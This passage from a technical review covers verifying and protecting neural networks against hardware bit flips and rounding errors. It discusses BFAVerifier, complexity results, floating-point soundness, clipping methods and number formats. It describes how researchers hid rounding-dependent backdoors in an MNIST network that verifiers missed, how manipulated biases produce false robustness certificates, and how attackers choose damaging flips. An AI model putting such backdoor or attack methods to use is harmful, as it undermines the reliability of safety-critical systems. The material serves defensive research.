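| ACAS Xu, six layers of 50 neurons, 8 bits | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
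| MNIST, 30 to 250 neurons, 8 bits, one flip, unaltered images | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| MNIST, three layers of 100 neurons | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| MNIST, five layers of 100 neurons | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

The ACAS Xu networks did badly even though the first stage cleared at least 98% of their parameters on average for every requirement. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, so clearing 99.8% still leaves about 26 that an attacker might use. In 100 of the 102 tasks where another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, which is when the advice matters most, altering one parameter was enough to change the advice for some input in the region. Of the 14 proofs, 13 concerned an aircraft that was far away.

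Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger networks resist bit flips better. With 100 neurons per layer and unaltered images, BFAVerifier proved robustness in 239 of 240 tasks. But the smaller networks don't show a steady trend, so a designer has to check the particular network. With five layers of 30 neurons, all 20 images were safe against any single flip, while with five layers of 50 neurons, none were.

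Running time limits the size of network this approach can handle. For the networks with 100 neurons per layer, the first stage took about 12 minutes for each unaltered image and 34 minutes when the pixels could change too. For the widest networks, with up to six million parameters, Zhang and colleagues report results only for sampled parameters. If the time per parameter stayed the same, the first stage would take about ten hours per image on the largest network, and in practice longer, because each calculation covers more neurons. They explain how to handle convolutional layers, which use the same weight in many places, but expect looser bounds there and report no experiments on them.

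Each proof also covers only the region around one image or one flight situation, and a camera will deliver images that nobody has checked. BFAVerifier may be more useful for deciding which parameters to protect. Its first stage lists the parameters it could not prove safe, sometimes as few as 0.01% of the total, and a designer can add stronger protection for those alone. The list is reliable only for the input regions that were checked, so those regions need to cover the intended use. An attacker with a copy of the network can use the same tool to find the most damaging bits.

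### How hard is the problem in general?

Complexity theory suggests that the long running times are not just a weakness of this particular tool. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* explains that checking whether a rectifier network is robust on a range of disturbed inputs is co-NP-complete. A problem is in the class co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly. Here the evidence is a single bad input, which anyone can check by running the network. "Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP, so no method can solve all cases of it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

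If the weights can vary over continuous ranges, the problem for rectifier networks becomes ∀ℝ-complete, the technical term for the link to polynomial equations and inequalities mentioned earlier. When the weights are known, the equations are linear once it is clear which rectifiers are on. Unknown weights multiply unknown activations, and over several layers these products build up polynomials. For instance, if a network uses the same weight w in two successive layers, its output for the input 1 can be w². That output is exactly 2 only if w is √2 or −√2, and neither number can be written out in finitely many digits. Guessing the weights and checking them therefore no longer works in general.

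Narrower ranges and simpler neurons don't make the problem easier in this sense. Even for a network without activation functions, searching for bad weights is as hard as solving general polynomial equations over the real numbers, although an efficient method can check all disturbed inputs. This matters for analogue chips, where every weight is slightly off.

The result does not carry over to a finite set of bit flips. Once the flips are chosen, every weight is a known number. Given those flips and the on-or-off state of each rectifier, a linear program can determine whether some input completes the attack. A proposed attack can therefore be checked in polynomial time, so proving that none exists is in co-NP. Having a finite set of flips also lets BFAVerifier use linear constraints, which can exactly express a 0-or-1 switch multiplied by a bounded activation, but not the product of two continuous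 unknowns.

However, verifying a network against bit flips is no easier than ordinary verification. Zhang and colleagues prove this by placing copies of a network side by side and requiring at least one copy to give a correct answer. If one parameter is altered, two copies are enough. The alteration can damage only one copy, so the requirement holds for every attack exactly when the original network is correct on all the inputs. A general method for bit flips would therefore also solve the ordinary problem. Zhang and colleagues call verification NP-complete, but their argument concerns finding an attack, so proving that no attack exists is co-NP-complete.

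If only one parameter is altered, the number of possible altered networks grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, and the main difficulty is verifying each one. With two or more, the number of combinations also becomes a serious obstacle. These classes describe the hardest cases, and BFAVerifier solved many practical cases within an hour. It is still unknown how hard the problem is when a single parameter varies over a continuous range, because the hardness proof relies on many uncertain parameters, some of which the network uses in two places.

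### Does the proof hold on the machine?

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold on a real chip, because the chip rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that bounds can be theoretically sound, meaning they contain the output computed in exact arithmetic, without being practically sound, meaning they contain the output the machine actually produces.

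A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 rounds to 2<sup>24</sup>. Evaluating 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> from left to right therefore gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic but 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order also matters, since 2<sup>24</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 gives 1 in both. On a real system, the order of additions depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and it can vary at random between runs.

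Szász and colleagues used this to hide a backdoor in an MNIST network. They added a neuron whose weights form such a sum and connected it so that its value determines whether the network classifies correctly. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's accuracy depended on the order of additions. On the same GPU with the same library, it was 98.11% accurate when given images in batches of ten and 0.11% when given them one at a time.

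They then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on 100 images. None reliably detected the backdoor that reacts to precision or the best-hidden of the three that react to the order of additions. The second result is less alarming in practice because that backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, but the verifiers had no way to rule it out.

These findings also affect BFAVerifier. The networks it checks store their weights as integers but convert them to floating-point numbers before calculating. Its first stage runs on GPUPoly, with a safeguard against rounding errors switched on. GPUPoly is a GPU version of DeepPoly, which was among the verifiers that missed both backdoors. The second stage uses a solver that also rounds numbers as it calculates, and researchers built networks that exploit rounding errors in such solvers in a 2021 study. The reliability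 of BFAVerifier's proofs therefore depends on how closely the arithmetic it assumes matches the chip's.

### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

A backdoor requires an attacker who supplies the weights. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* also examines networks that nobody has tampered with. It tests a certifier that compares a classifier's margin with the largest change that the Lipschitz constant allows. The certifier's calculations are exact and formally verified, but it assumes that the network's are exact too. Lipschitz bounds usually overestimate the effect of a disturbance, so they might also cover the rounding error.

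For each of three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, a search found 30 pairs of inputs that refute a certificate. The two inputs in each pair were at most about two millionths apart, far less than any disturbance of practical interest. At the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3, the search found no false certificate for any test image.

This changes if an attacker can choose the biases. One experiment added one million to the bias of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer, and the output layer subtracted the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. But around one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so 1,000,000 + 0.03 rounds to 1,000,000. Rounding errors in the output layer grow in proportion to these values, and the subtraction does not remove them.

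The altered network was 98.33% accurate, against 98.40% before, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the certificate was false: a search found another image within the certified radius that the network labeled differently. The same manipulation produced 204 false certificates for a network that classifies clothing and 370 for a CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9% of the latter's certificates. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss examples.

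The remedy is to require a larger margin. Let m̂(x) be the margin that the machine computes for input x, L the Lipschitz constant of the margin and r the certified radius. Let E<sub>0</sub> be a bound on the rounding error of the margin at x, and E<sub>r</sub> a bound that holds at every input within r. The label is safe if, for every competing label,

$$\hat{m}(x) - L\,r - E_0 - E_r > 0$$

This argument works like the combined bound for faults and disturbed inputs, with rounding in place of the fault. Rounding counts twice because the computer rounds when it evaluates both the original and the disturbed input. For example, a margin of 0.5 with L = 1 and r = 0.3 leaves a buffer of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The certificate remains valid if the two rounding bounds are 0.01 and 0.02, since they add up to 0.03, but not if both are 0.15, since they add up to 0.3.

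The rounding bounds hold for any order of additions, which removes one of the problems that Szász and colleagues describe. The method also checks that no value overflows. But the designer must know the number format, and the proof applies only if every operation rounds by the standard rules, so it does not cover specialised hardware that combines or shortens operations. A proof assistant checked the theory but not the Python program that applies it.

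The table shows the share of test inputs that received a certificate. For the last column, the certifier also ran each input in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and used the measured differences to tighten its bounds. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS contains measurements from simulated particle collisions.

| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
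|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing images | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| HIGGS | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The loss is small for most of these networks but severe for CIFAR-10, where rounding errors are much larger relative to the allowance for disturbances. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, while the allowance grows with the radius. The norm of a typical CIFAR-10 input is 207 times its certified radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point. The method rejects every known false certificate, but for the three networks with manipulated biases it does so by certifying no images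 at the usual radii.

Other verifiers lose more certified accuracy when they guard against rounding error. With GPUPoly's rounding safeguard set for 32-bit networks, the share of images both correctly classified and certified was 90.5% for the MNIST classifier, but at most 0.02% for each of the four other image classifiers in the comparison. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* counts DeepPoly among the verifiers that are sound for floating-point networks, whereas Szász and colleagues found that it is not. This disagreement makes it risky to rely on a tool's general claim of soundness without checking which floating-point format and order of operations the claim covers.

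A designer could extend the rounding bounds to networks with flipped bits. The bounds depend on how much each layer can magnify a vector, and changing one weight by δ raises that maximum magnification by at most |δ|. In a quantised network, δ has a known limit, so the designer can calculate the rounding bound for every altered network in advance. In a 32-bit floating-point network, a flipped exponent bit can make the weight, and therefore the rounding bound, extremely large.

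Szász and colleagues point to two other remedies. If the chip always performs its operations in the same known order, a verifier can follow that order and round in the same way. The designer can also use fixed-point arithmetic, in which numbers have a fixed number of digits after the point and rounding errors have a known limit. Sums of such numbers are exact in any order as long as nothing overflows. BFAVerifier does not yet cover chips that use fixed-point arithmetic throughout, because it assumes that only the parameters are quantised.

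## How well does clipping internal values work?

Clipping, which keeps internal values within a preset range, works on networks of any size and adds little computation. BFAVerifier can determine whether bit flips change a label, but only for networks of a few hundred neurons whose weights are small integers. Many deployed networks are much larger, and some use floating-point weights, which a single flipped exponent bit can make enormous.

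### Ranger: limits taken from the training data

Clipping methods are usually compared with Ranger, which Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) presented in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*. Ranger relies on two properties of vision networks. Most of their operations are monotone, so larger input errors produce larger output errors, and an error that seriously damages the output was usually large where it began. The networks also tolerate small errors, because the predicted label stays the same as long as its score remains the highest. Clipping makes a large error smaller, so the network can often tolerate it without repeating any computation.

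To set the limits, the designer runs the network on about 20% of its training data and records the smallest and largest activation in each layer. For VGG16, an image classifier, this took 186,056 images and about an hour. A function such as tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, needs no recording. In operation, Ranger replaces any value above the upper limit u with u and any value below the lower limit l with l:

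$$\text{clip}(x) = \min(\max(x,\, l),\, u)$$

Clipping only the activation functions leaves gaps, because faults can also occur in the operations between them. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a rectifier with an upper limit of 10 sends a value of 2 to a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. A convolution then copies the result to n outputs, which pass through a second rectifier with a limit of 1,000. A bit flip in the pooling step adds 1,024, so the 2 becomes 1,026. If only the rectifiers clip, the error isn't limited until the second one, and all n outputs are 1,000 instead of 2.

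But pooling cannot return more than its largest input, so the first rectifier's limit of 10 is also valid for pooling. Applying that limit reduces the 1,026 to 10 before the convolution copies it, so the n outputs are 10. Ranger extends limits in this way to pooling, reshaping (which only rearranges values) and concatenation (which joins the outputs of two layers). For concatenation, it uses the lower of the two lower limits and the higher of the two upper limits.

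### What Ranger achieved

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers and two steering networks, Nvidia's Dave and one from Comma.ai. They chose ten inputs per network and flipped one random bit in a computed value in each run. They did 5,000 runs per network, or 3,000 for the three classifiers trained on ImageNet. They assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, so they left the weights intact. They injected no faults into the last layer because its values determine the output so directly that clipping them does not help. In VGG16, this layer holds only 0.0047% of the values that a fault could hit, and a designer can duplicate it with little overhead.

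An output counted as silently corrupted if a classifier gave the wrong label or a steering network gave an angle that was wrong by more than a threshold. The thresholds were 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees, and the steering figures in the table are averages over them.

| Networks and faults | Silent corruption without clipping | With Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers, one flip | 14.92% | 0.44% |
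| Comma.ai steering, one flip | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Dave steering, one flip | 20.42% | 7.35% |
| Two classifiers, two to five flips | 47.55% | 0.87% |
| Both steering networks, two to five flips | 58.38% | 6.97% |
| All eight networks, 16-bit numbers, one flip | 15.11% | 0.93% |

Clipping reduced the failure rate of LeNet, a small digit classifier, from about 20% to zero in 5,000 runs. The true rate could still be as high as 0.06% at 95% confidence, and the ten images tested may not represent all others.

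Dave improved less because it ends with an arctangent, which converts a number into an angle in radians. Near zero, a change of 0.27 in that number changes the angle by 15 degrees, so an error can stay within every clipping limit and still steer the car badly. The Comma.ai network outputs degrees directly, so its output would have to be wrong by 15 to cause the same steering error. When Chen and colleagues retrained Dave to output degrees, its corruption rate without clipping was 22.54%. Judging from their overall average for the steering networks, Ranger reduced this to about 4.5%.

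Tightening the limits to cover 99.9% of the recorded activations, instead of all of them, further reduced the rate for the retrained network, to 2.9%. The rate of errors above 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%. However, the tighter limits made steering less accurate when there was no fault. The average deviation rose only from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, which Chen and colleagues regard as a marginal loss. But the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, rose by 41%, so the tighter limits seem to have made some commands much worse.

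With the original limits, none of the eight networks lost any accuracy. Ranger increased arithmetic operations by 0.53% on average, and the measured running time rose from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds, about 2.4%. Running everything three times and taking a vote would increase computation by 200%.

### The bound that follows from clipping

These rates are averages over random flips, but clipping also makes a worst-case proof possible. It supplies the cap on transmitted values without which, as El Mhamdi and Guerraoui showed, a single Byzantine neuron can push the output arbitrarily far. If an activation lies between 0 and b in the undisturbed network, and clipping keeps the disturbed value between 0 and b as well, the two differ by at most b. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the layers after the clip. As long as those layers work correctly, the output error satisfies

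$$|f_d(x) - f(x)| \le b\,L$$

If a fault in an earlier layer corrupts all N activations at the clip, the Euclidean length of the change can reach b√N, so the bound becomes b√N × L. In both cases, f must be the network with clipping installed, because clipping can also alter valid values.

The bound works well for the pooling example. Suppose the convolution copies its input to 100 outputs, which multiplies the length of any change by √100 = 10. With a limit of 10 on the pooling step, the bound is 10 × 10 = 100. The actual error is 8 in each output, or a Euclidean length of 80. Without the limit, the error would be 998 in each output, or a length of 9,980.

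For ordinary image classifiers, the bound is far too loose to guarantee that a label won't change. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) recorded upper limits between 1 and 45 for the layers of ResNet-50 and between 20 and 360 for those of VGG-16. Suppose one activation with a limit of 45 is wrong and the later layers have an L of only 1, which is very small for a normally trained network. A score can then move by up to 45. The photograph that Brau and colleagues used as an example had a margin of 10.2, so its label is guaranteed not to change only if no score moves by more than 5.1, which would require an L below about 0.11.

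A realistic L is much larger. The margin of Brau and colleagues' classifier fell from 10.2 to zero within an input distance of about 0.07, so the network magnifies some input changes by a factor of at least 145. If the layers after the clip magnified an error by 145, one wrong activation could move the margin by 45 × 145, or about 6,500.

Measured damage is far smaller than the bound. When Geissler and colleagues flipped one random bit in an activation of ResNet-50, the label became wrong in only 1.3% of cases, even without clipping. Most flips hit bits that have little effect, and a wrong activation rarely pushes the scores in the most harmful direction. The bound covers the rare cases where it does, for any number of flips before the clip. Testing random flips can't guarantee this. The bound is useful only if the limits are low and the later layers magnify errors little. For example, with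 a limit of 1 and an L of 1, one wrong activation can't change the label if the margin exceeds 2.

### A safety case based on clipping

Since the proof is too weak for ordinary networks, Geissler and colleagues tried to support clipping with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. Their overall goal is that a classifier stays sufficiently safe when transient bit flips occur. For this, the system must detect critical errors, mitigate them and not make the remaining ones more severe. They express the risk as a sum over fault types i:

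$$\text{Risk} = \sum_i P_{\text{failure}}(i)\,\big[(1-P_{\text{detection}}(i)) + (1-P_{\text{mitigation}}(i))\big] \times \text{Severity}(i)$$

The safety argument depends on having suitable independent data for setting the limits and on injecting faults that resemble real ones. It also requires a number format with eight exponent bits, and a fallback system or a repeated run to handle infinite and undefined values.

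For detection, any value outside its limits raises an alarm. Geissler and colleagues injected one random bit flip per image into ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, this time including flips in stored weights. Between 98.9% and 100% of the wrong labels came with an alarm. Detection works so well for weights because more than 99% of the wrong labels from weight flips were caused by flips of the top exponent bit, which make a weight enormous. False alarms were more common for flips in activations. Excluding infinite and undefined values, 18% of the alarms in VGG-16 came with a correct label.

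They compared five ways to mitigate errors by replacing values outside the limits. Several use feature maps, the grids of activations that each filter in a convolutional layer produces.

| Method | Replacement for a value above the limit |
|---|---|
| Ranger | The limit |
| Clipper | Zero |
| Backflip | Zero, 2 or the limit, depending on the size of the excess |
| FmapAvg | The average at the same position in the layer's intact feature maps |
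| FmapRescale | A value inside the range, scaled down in proportion |

Backflip infers which bit has flipped from how far a value exceeds the limit. Only a flip of the top exponent bit can multiply a value by more than 2<sup>64</sup>, so a result more than 2<sup>64</sup> times the limit must come from that bit. The original value was then below 2, and Backflip returns zero. It returns 2 for results between twice and 2<sup>64</sup> times the limit, and the limit itself for smaller results that still exceed it.

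The replacements lie in the permitted range, except for Backflip's fixed value of 2 in layers with a limit below 2. The bound b × L is therefore the same for all five methods wherever the limit is at least 2, but their measured results differ. When only sign and exponent bits flipped, Clipper, Backflip and FmapAvg reduced silent corruption from weight faults to about 1% or less. Ranger did much worse, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet, because a wrong weight can corrupt a whole feature map, and Ranger then leaves a high value at every corrupted position. For flips in activations, Clipper and Backflip kept the silent corruption rate below 0.5%, and Ranger was also very effective except in AlexNet.

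These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that resetting large values to zero made VGG16 wrong on three of five inputs. Their test measured the accuracy of the original network, in which large activations are valid, so zero was a poor replacement for them. Geissler and colleagues had confirmed that no undisturbed test image produced values outside their limits, so every value they reset was wrong. Zero is a good replacement for a corrupted activation because most activations are small.

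In tests on traffic camera images, a mistake counted as critical if it made a road user seem less vulnerable, for instance by labelling a pedestrian as a car or as background. Clipper and Backflip prevented more than 99% of the most common type of critical mistake caused by faults in weights, and more than 91% of the most common type caused by faults in activations. Among the remaining mistakes, the share that were critical was similar to or lower than in the unprotected network.

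### A separate limit for each neuron

Clipper's rule comes from *FT-ClipAct* (2019), which predates Ranger and tunes each layer's threshold after recording that layer's largest activations. A limit for a whole layer still has to accommodate the neuron with the highest activations, so it is too high for the others. If one neuron reaches 40 and another never exceeds 2, a shared limit of 40 lets the second output twenty times its normal maximum.

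Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021), in *FitAct*, give each neuron i its own limit λ<sub>i</sub>. They first set it to the largest activation that the neuron reaches on the training data. They then keep the weights fixed and train only the limits, adding a penalty to the loss that pulls all N limits down:

$$\text{loss} + \frac{\zeta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i^2$$

The constant ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Training needs a smooth function, so a hard cut-off at λ<sub>i</sub> will not do. With a sign in the published formula corrected, the activation function for positive x is

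$$\frac{x}{1 + e^{\,k(x-\lambda_i)}}$$

where k controls how steeply it falls. With a limit of 10 and k = 2, an input of 5 stays at almost exactly 5, an input of 20 becomes practically zero, and an input of 9 becomes 7.9. Valid values just below the limit thus lose some of their size, and training has to balance this loss against the protection.

Ghavami and colleagues flipped random bits in the stored weights and in the clipping limits, which are also held in memory that can fail. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with three flips per million bits, or about 96 flips per million 32-bit parameters.

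| Network | No faults | Trained limit per neuron | Zero above one limit per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 95.0% | 84.8% | 52.5% |
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 90.3% | 61.6% |

Ranger gave almost no protection at this fault rate. Ghavami and colleagues explain that the value Ranger substitutes is still large and disturbs later layers, which is consistent with Geissler and colleagues' results. The comparison puts Ranger at a disadvantage because its designers assumed intact weights and a single fault per run. Limits for each neuron add more overhead than Ranger does, increasing running time by between 4.5% and 11% and memory use by up to about 5%.

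### Clipping in transformers

Transformers need limits in different places than convolutional networks do. In a convolutional network, each filter processes a small area of the image, which keeps an error local at first. Attention combines information from the whole image, so one wrong value can affect every position after a single layer. An attention block also contains a softmax, a function that turns scores into weights adding up to 1, and clipping its output would disrupt the block's normal operation.

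Ranger and Clipper limit only the values in activation layers. *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) also limits the linear layers inside the attention blocks, and sets every value outside the limits to zero. The paper tested this by flipping single sign or exponent bits in DINO-DETR, a transformer that finds objects in images. Without protection, such a flip could make the model miss objects or report "ghost objects" with high confidence. With the added limits, the share of images with faulty detections fell to nearly 0% for flips in activations and below about 3% for flips in weights. Ranger and Clipper left more errors.

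The same rule did not work as well in a related model, Lite-DETR. Syed and colleagues had to replace out-of-range values with zero in the activation layers and with the limit itself in the linear layers, which reduced faulty detections from 4.5% to 0.5% for bit flips in activations. A designer therefore can't assume that a clipping rule tested on one architecture will suit another. Results from text generation confirm this. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models and measured average corruption rates of 2.83% with Ranger, 2.61% with Global Clipper and 0.25% with limits on the layers they identified as critical.

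A newer method, *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon et al., 2026), restores a corrupted value to its own former range instead of clipping it at a limit for the whole layer. It uses the two spare bytes that GPU memory provides for every 32 bytes of data. These bytes normally hold an error-correcting code for the exact bits, but that code fails when a defect corrupts many bits at once. *RangeGuard* divides the possible values into a few ranges and encodes only the range each value belongs to. If a value has changed range by the time the processor reads it, the hardware works out the original range and returns a representative value from it.

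Suppose a weight of 0.3 falls in the range from 0.25 to 0.5, whose representative value is 0.375, and a bit flip turns the weight into 10<sup>38</sup>. The hardware then returns 0.375, an error of 0.075. In general, the error is at most the width of the range, as long as the code can correct the damage, which may affect up to 64 of the 256 bits in a block.

In simulations, ResNet-50 with RangeGuard stayed close to its normal accuracy with up to one flipped bit in ten million, ten times the rate at which the unprotected network broke down. Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, tolerated about 10,000 times the rate it could without protection. The extra decoding slowed a simulated GPU by 0.008%. However, RangeGuard protects only stored values, so a designer still needs clipping or another safeguard for errors in the arithmetic.

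### Errors within the limits

Clipping leaves a wrong value unchanged if it lies inside the permitted range. This seems to matter little for classifiers when the errors are random bit flips. In Geissler and colleagues' tests, a single weight flip that triggered no alarm led to a wrong label at most about once in 5,000 cases. Steering networks are more vulnerable because any error in the output changes the steering, and the failures that remained after clipping with Ranger increased with the number of flips.

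Real defects may also produce far more errors within the clipping limits than the experiments did. In Tung and colleagues' simulations of faulty GPU logic, almost all corrupted values were zeros or ordinary-looking numbers, and zero is always within the limits for a rectifier network. Many of these errors would be too small to change a label, but none of the clipping studies tested this mix of errors. Their success rates therefore apply to bit flips and may not carry over to permanent defects in a chip's circuits.

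### Valid values outside the limits

A valid activation can exceed a limit when an input differs from the data used to set that limit. In VGG16, Chen and colleagues saw this in five of 50,000 cases, with no loss of accuracy, but their validation images resembled the training images. A vehicle's camera may record snow or glare that was absent from the data used to set the limits.

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of unsuitable limits by setting them for a language model on data from other tasks, then giving it 50 questions that it normally answered correctly. Without any fault, clipping made between 1.09% and 1.81% of the answers wrong. A single bit flip in an unprotected model made 0.92% to 3.03% wrong. Unsuitable limits affect every run, while hardware faults are rare, so at anything like the one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours that Lei and colleagues found, such limits would cause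 far more wrong answers than they prevent. A designer should therefore check the limits on data from the intended use and count how often they take effect when there is no fault.

### Undefined values

Clipping catches infinity because it exceeds any upper limit. It can miss NaN, the marker for an invalid result, because NaN is neither larger nor smaller than any number, so a rule that replaces values above the limit leaves it unchanged. In most calculations, one NaN makes the whole result NaN.

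NaN values can account for much of the damage that remains after clipping. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) compares a network that uses rectifiers with one whose activation functions have a bounded output. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight caused errors in 35.5% of cases with rectifiers and 17.9% with a bounded function based on the sigmoid. Almost all of the errors that remained with the bounded function came from the 14.5% of weights with a magnitude between 1 and 2, which the flip turns into NaN.

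Syed and colleagues replace NaN and infinity with zero so the network can continue. Geissler and colleagues stop the run when either value appears and rely on a fallback, such as a second classifier or an emergency stop. With ten flipped weight bits, clipping reduced the share of runs with NaN or infinite values from 15% to 0.2% in ResNet-50. The share stayed at 22% in VGG-16 and 26% in AlexNet, so the fallback would be needed in about a quarter of those runs.

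### An attacker who knows the limits

Measured corruption rates are averages over random flips, but an attacker will choose flips that the limits do not stop. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that, in networks that compute with 8-bit integers, Ranger's limits coincided with the existing 8-bit range in 91% of the activation layers, so clipping added almost no protection against deliberate flips. Chen and colleagues had expected Ranger to remain effective with 8-bit numbers but did not test this.

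The bound b × L holds however the flips were caused, including by an attacker. It requires the limits, the clipping operation and the later layers to stay intact, but an attacker who can write to memory may be able to change the limits or the later weights too. To rely on the bound, a designer has to protect these parts by other means and choose a network in which b and L are small enough for the bound to be useful.

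## Which number formats and architectures keep errors small?

Clipping limits the size of a wrong value after a fault occurs. A designer can also reduce the damage beforehand by choosing a number format in which a flipped bit changes a weight only slightly, or an architecture in which a wrong weight has little effect on the output.

### The expected error of one neuron

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculate the average damage for a neuron that adds up the products w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, with weights stored as B-bit integers. They assume that every stored bit flips independently with probability p. A flip changes the weight by the bit's place value V, up or down, which contributes a variance of p(1 − p)V². The squares of the place values add up to

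$$1 + 4 + 16 + \dots + 4^{B-1} = \frac{4^B - 1}{3}$$

The errors don't quite average out to zero, because a stored 0 can only become a 1 and a stored 1 can only become a 0. The mean error of a weight w is −p(1 + 2w). The neuron multiplies each weight error by the input x<sub>i</sub>, and the expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the mean:

$$E\big[(y'-y)^2\big] = p(1-p)\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}\sum_i x_i^2 \;+\; p^2\Big(\sum_i x_i(1+2w_i)\Big)^2$$

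For 8 bits, the fraction is 21,845, of which the top bit contributes 16,384. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs of size 1 and p is one in a million. The first term is then 2.2 and the second is below 0.001, so the root-mean-square error is about 1.5 integer steps. Errors of that size aren't typical, because none of the 800 bits flips in 99.92% of cases, and if a top bit flips, the sum is wrong by 128 steps.

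### Why floating point is worse

Flipping exponent bit j (counting from 0) of a floating-point weight multiplies or divides its value by 2 to the power 2<sup>j</sup>. For the top exponent bit, this factor is 2<sup>128</sup> in a 32-bit number and 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 in FP16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits. BF16, another 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits like the 32-bit format, so its factor is also 2<sup>128</sup>.

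If each bit flips with probability p, the expected squared error of a 32-bit floating-point weight of 0.5 is about 3 × 10<sup>76</sup> times p. This average is useless for predicting what usually happens, and counting the dangerous flips, those in the top exponent bit, is more informative. Bacellar and colleagues tested a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons. For MNIST digits, such a network has about 203,000 weights, each with one top exponent bit. A p of 10<sup>−5</sup> flips about two of these bits on average, and the accuracy of their 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point networks collapsed at roughly this value of p.

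Larger models show the same divide between harmless and harmful bits. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) found an abrupt transition between the two in every format it tested. For the language model Llama-3 8B in FP16, damage began at bit 10, the lowest exponent bit. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), flipping the top exponent bit during FP16 calculations cut one model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions to 63%, while flips at other positions left it between 80% and 93%.

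The safer 16-bit format depends on the test. *Not All Errors Are Equal* found BF16 more vulnerable than FP16, as the factors above suggest. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studied training on GPUs with permanent faults and found FP16 more vulnerable than BF16, and an 8-bit floating-point format more resilient than both. This is possibly because an enormous error makes a training run fail visibly, while a moderate one can spoil the result unnoticed. Runs in the 8-bit format either absorbed the faults or diverged.

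### Does lower precision help?

Bacellar and colleagues rank binary weights as the most resilient, followed by plain integers, integers with a scale factor, and floating point. They argue that fewer bits mean smaller errors, since the largest possible error of an integer grows in proportion to 2<sup>B</sup>. This is true of errors counted in integer steps, but the paper's theorem for weights with a scale factor S multiplies the expected squared error by S². S is the size of each step, and it has to be larger for fewer bits to cover the same range.

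If 2<sup>B</sup> evenly spaced values cover the range from −R to R, S is 2R/(2<sup>B</sup> − 1). For small p, the leading term becomes

$$p\,S^2\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}\sum_i x_i^2 \;=\; p\,R^2\cdot\frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{2^B+1}{2^B-1}\sum_i x_i^2$$

| Bits per weight | Largest weight change from one flip | Expected squared error, in units of pR²Σx² |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 R | 1.33 |
| 8 | 1.00 R | 1.34 |
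| 4 | 1.07 R | 1.51 |
| 2 | 1.33 R | 2.22 |
| 1 | 2 R | 4 |

At a fixed range, lower precision makes the expected error slightly larger, because dropping the low bits eliminates only the flips that do little damage.

In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with all weights restricted to between −0.1 and 0.1, then flipped 1% of the stored bits at random. The share of wrong labels rose from 4.8% to 8.9% with 8-bit weights and from 5.3% to 10.6% with 4-bit weights. For deliberately chosen flips, *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) found no obvious relation between precision (4, 6 or 8 bits) and the number of flips needed to ruin a classifier.

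Integers have a large advantage over floating point because of their limited range, not their number of bits. Most exponents in a floating-point format represent values that the network never uses, and a bit flip can produce those values.

Binary networks also have smaller errors relative to the size of their weights. Most weights in an ordinary network are much smaller than the largest one. If their root-mean-square size is R/5, the expected squared error of an 8-bit weight is 1.34p/0.04, or about 34p, times the mean squared weight. In a binary network every weight has size R, so the ratio is only 4p, even though the absolute error is larger.

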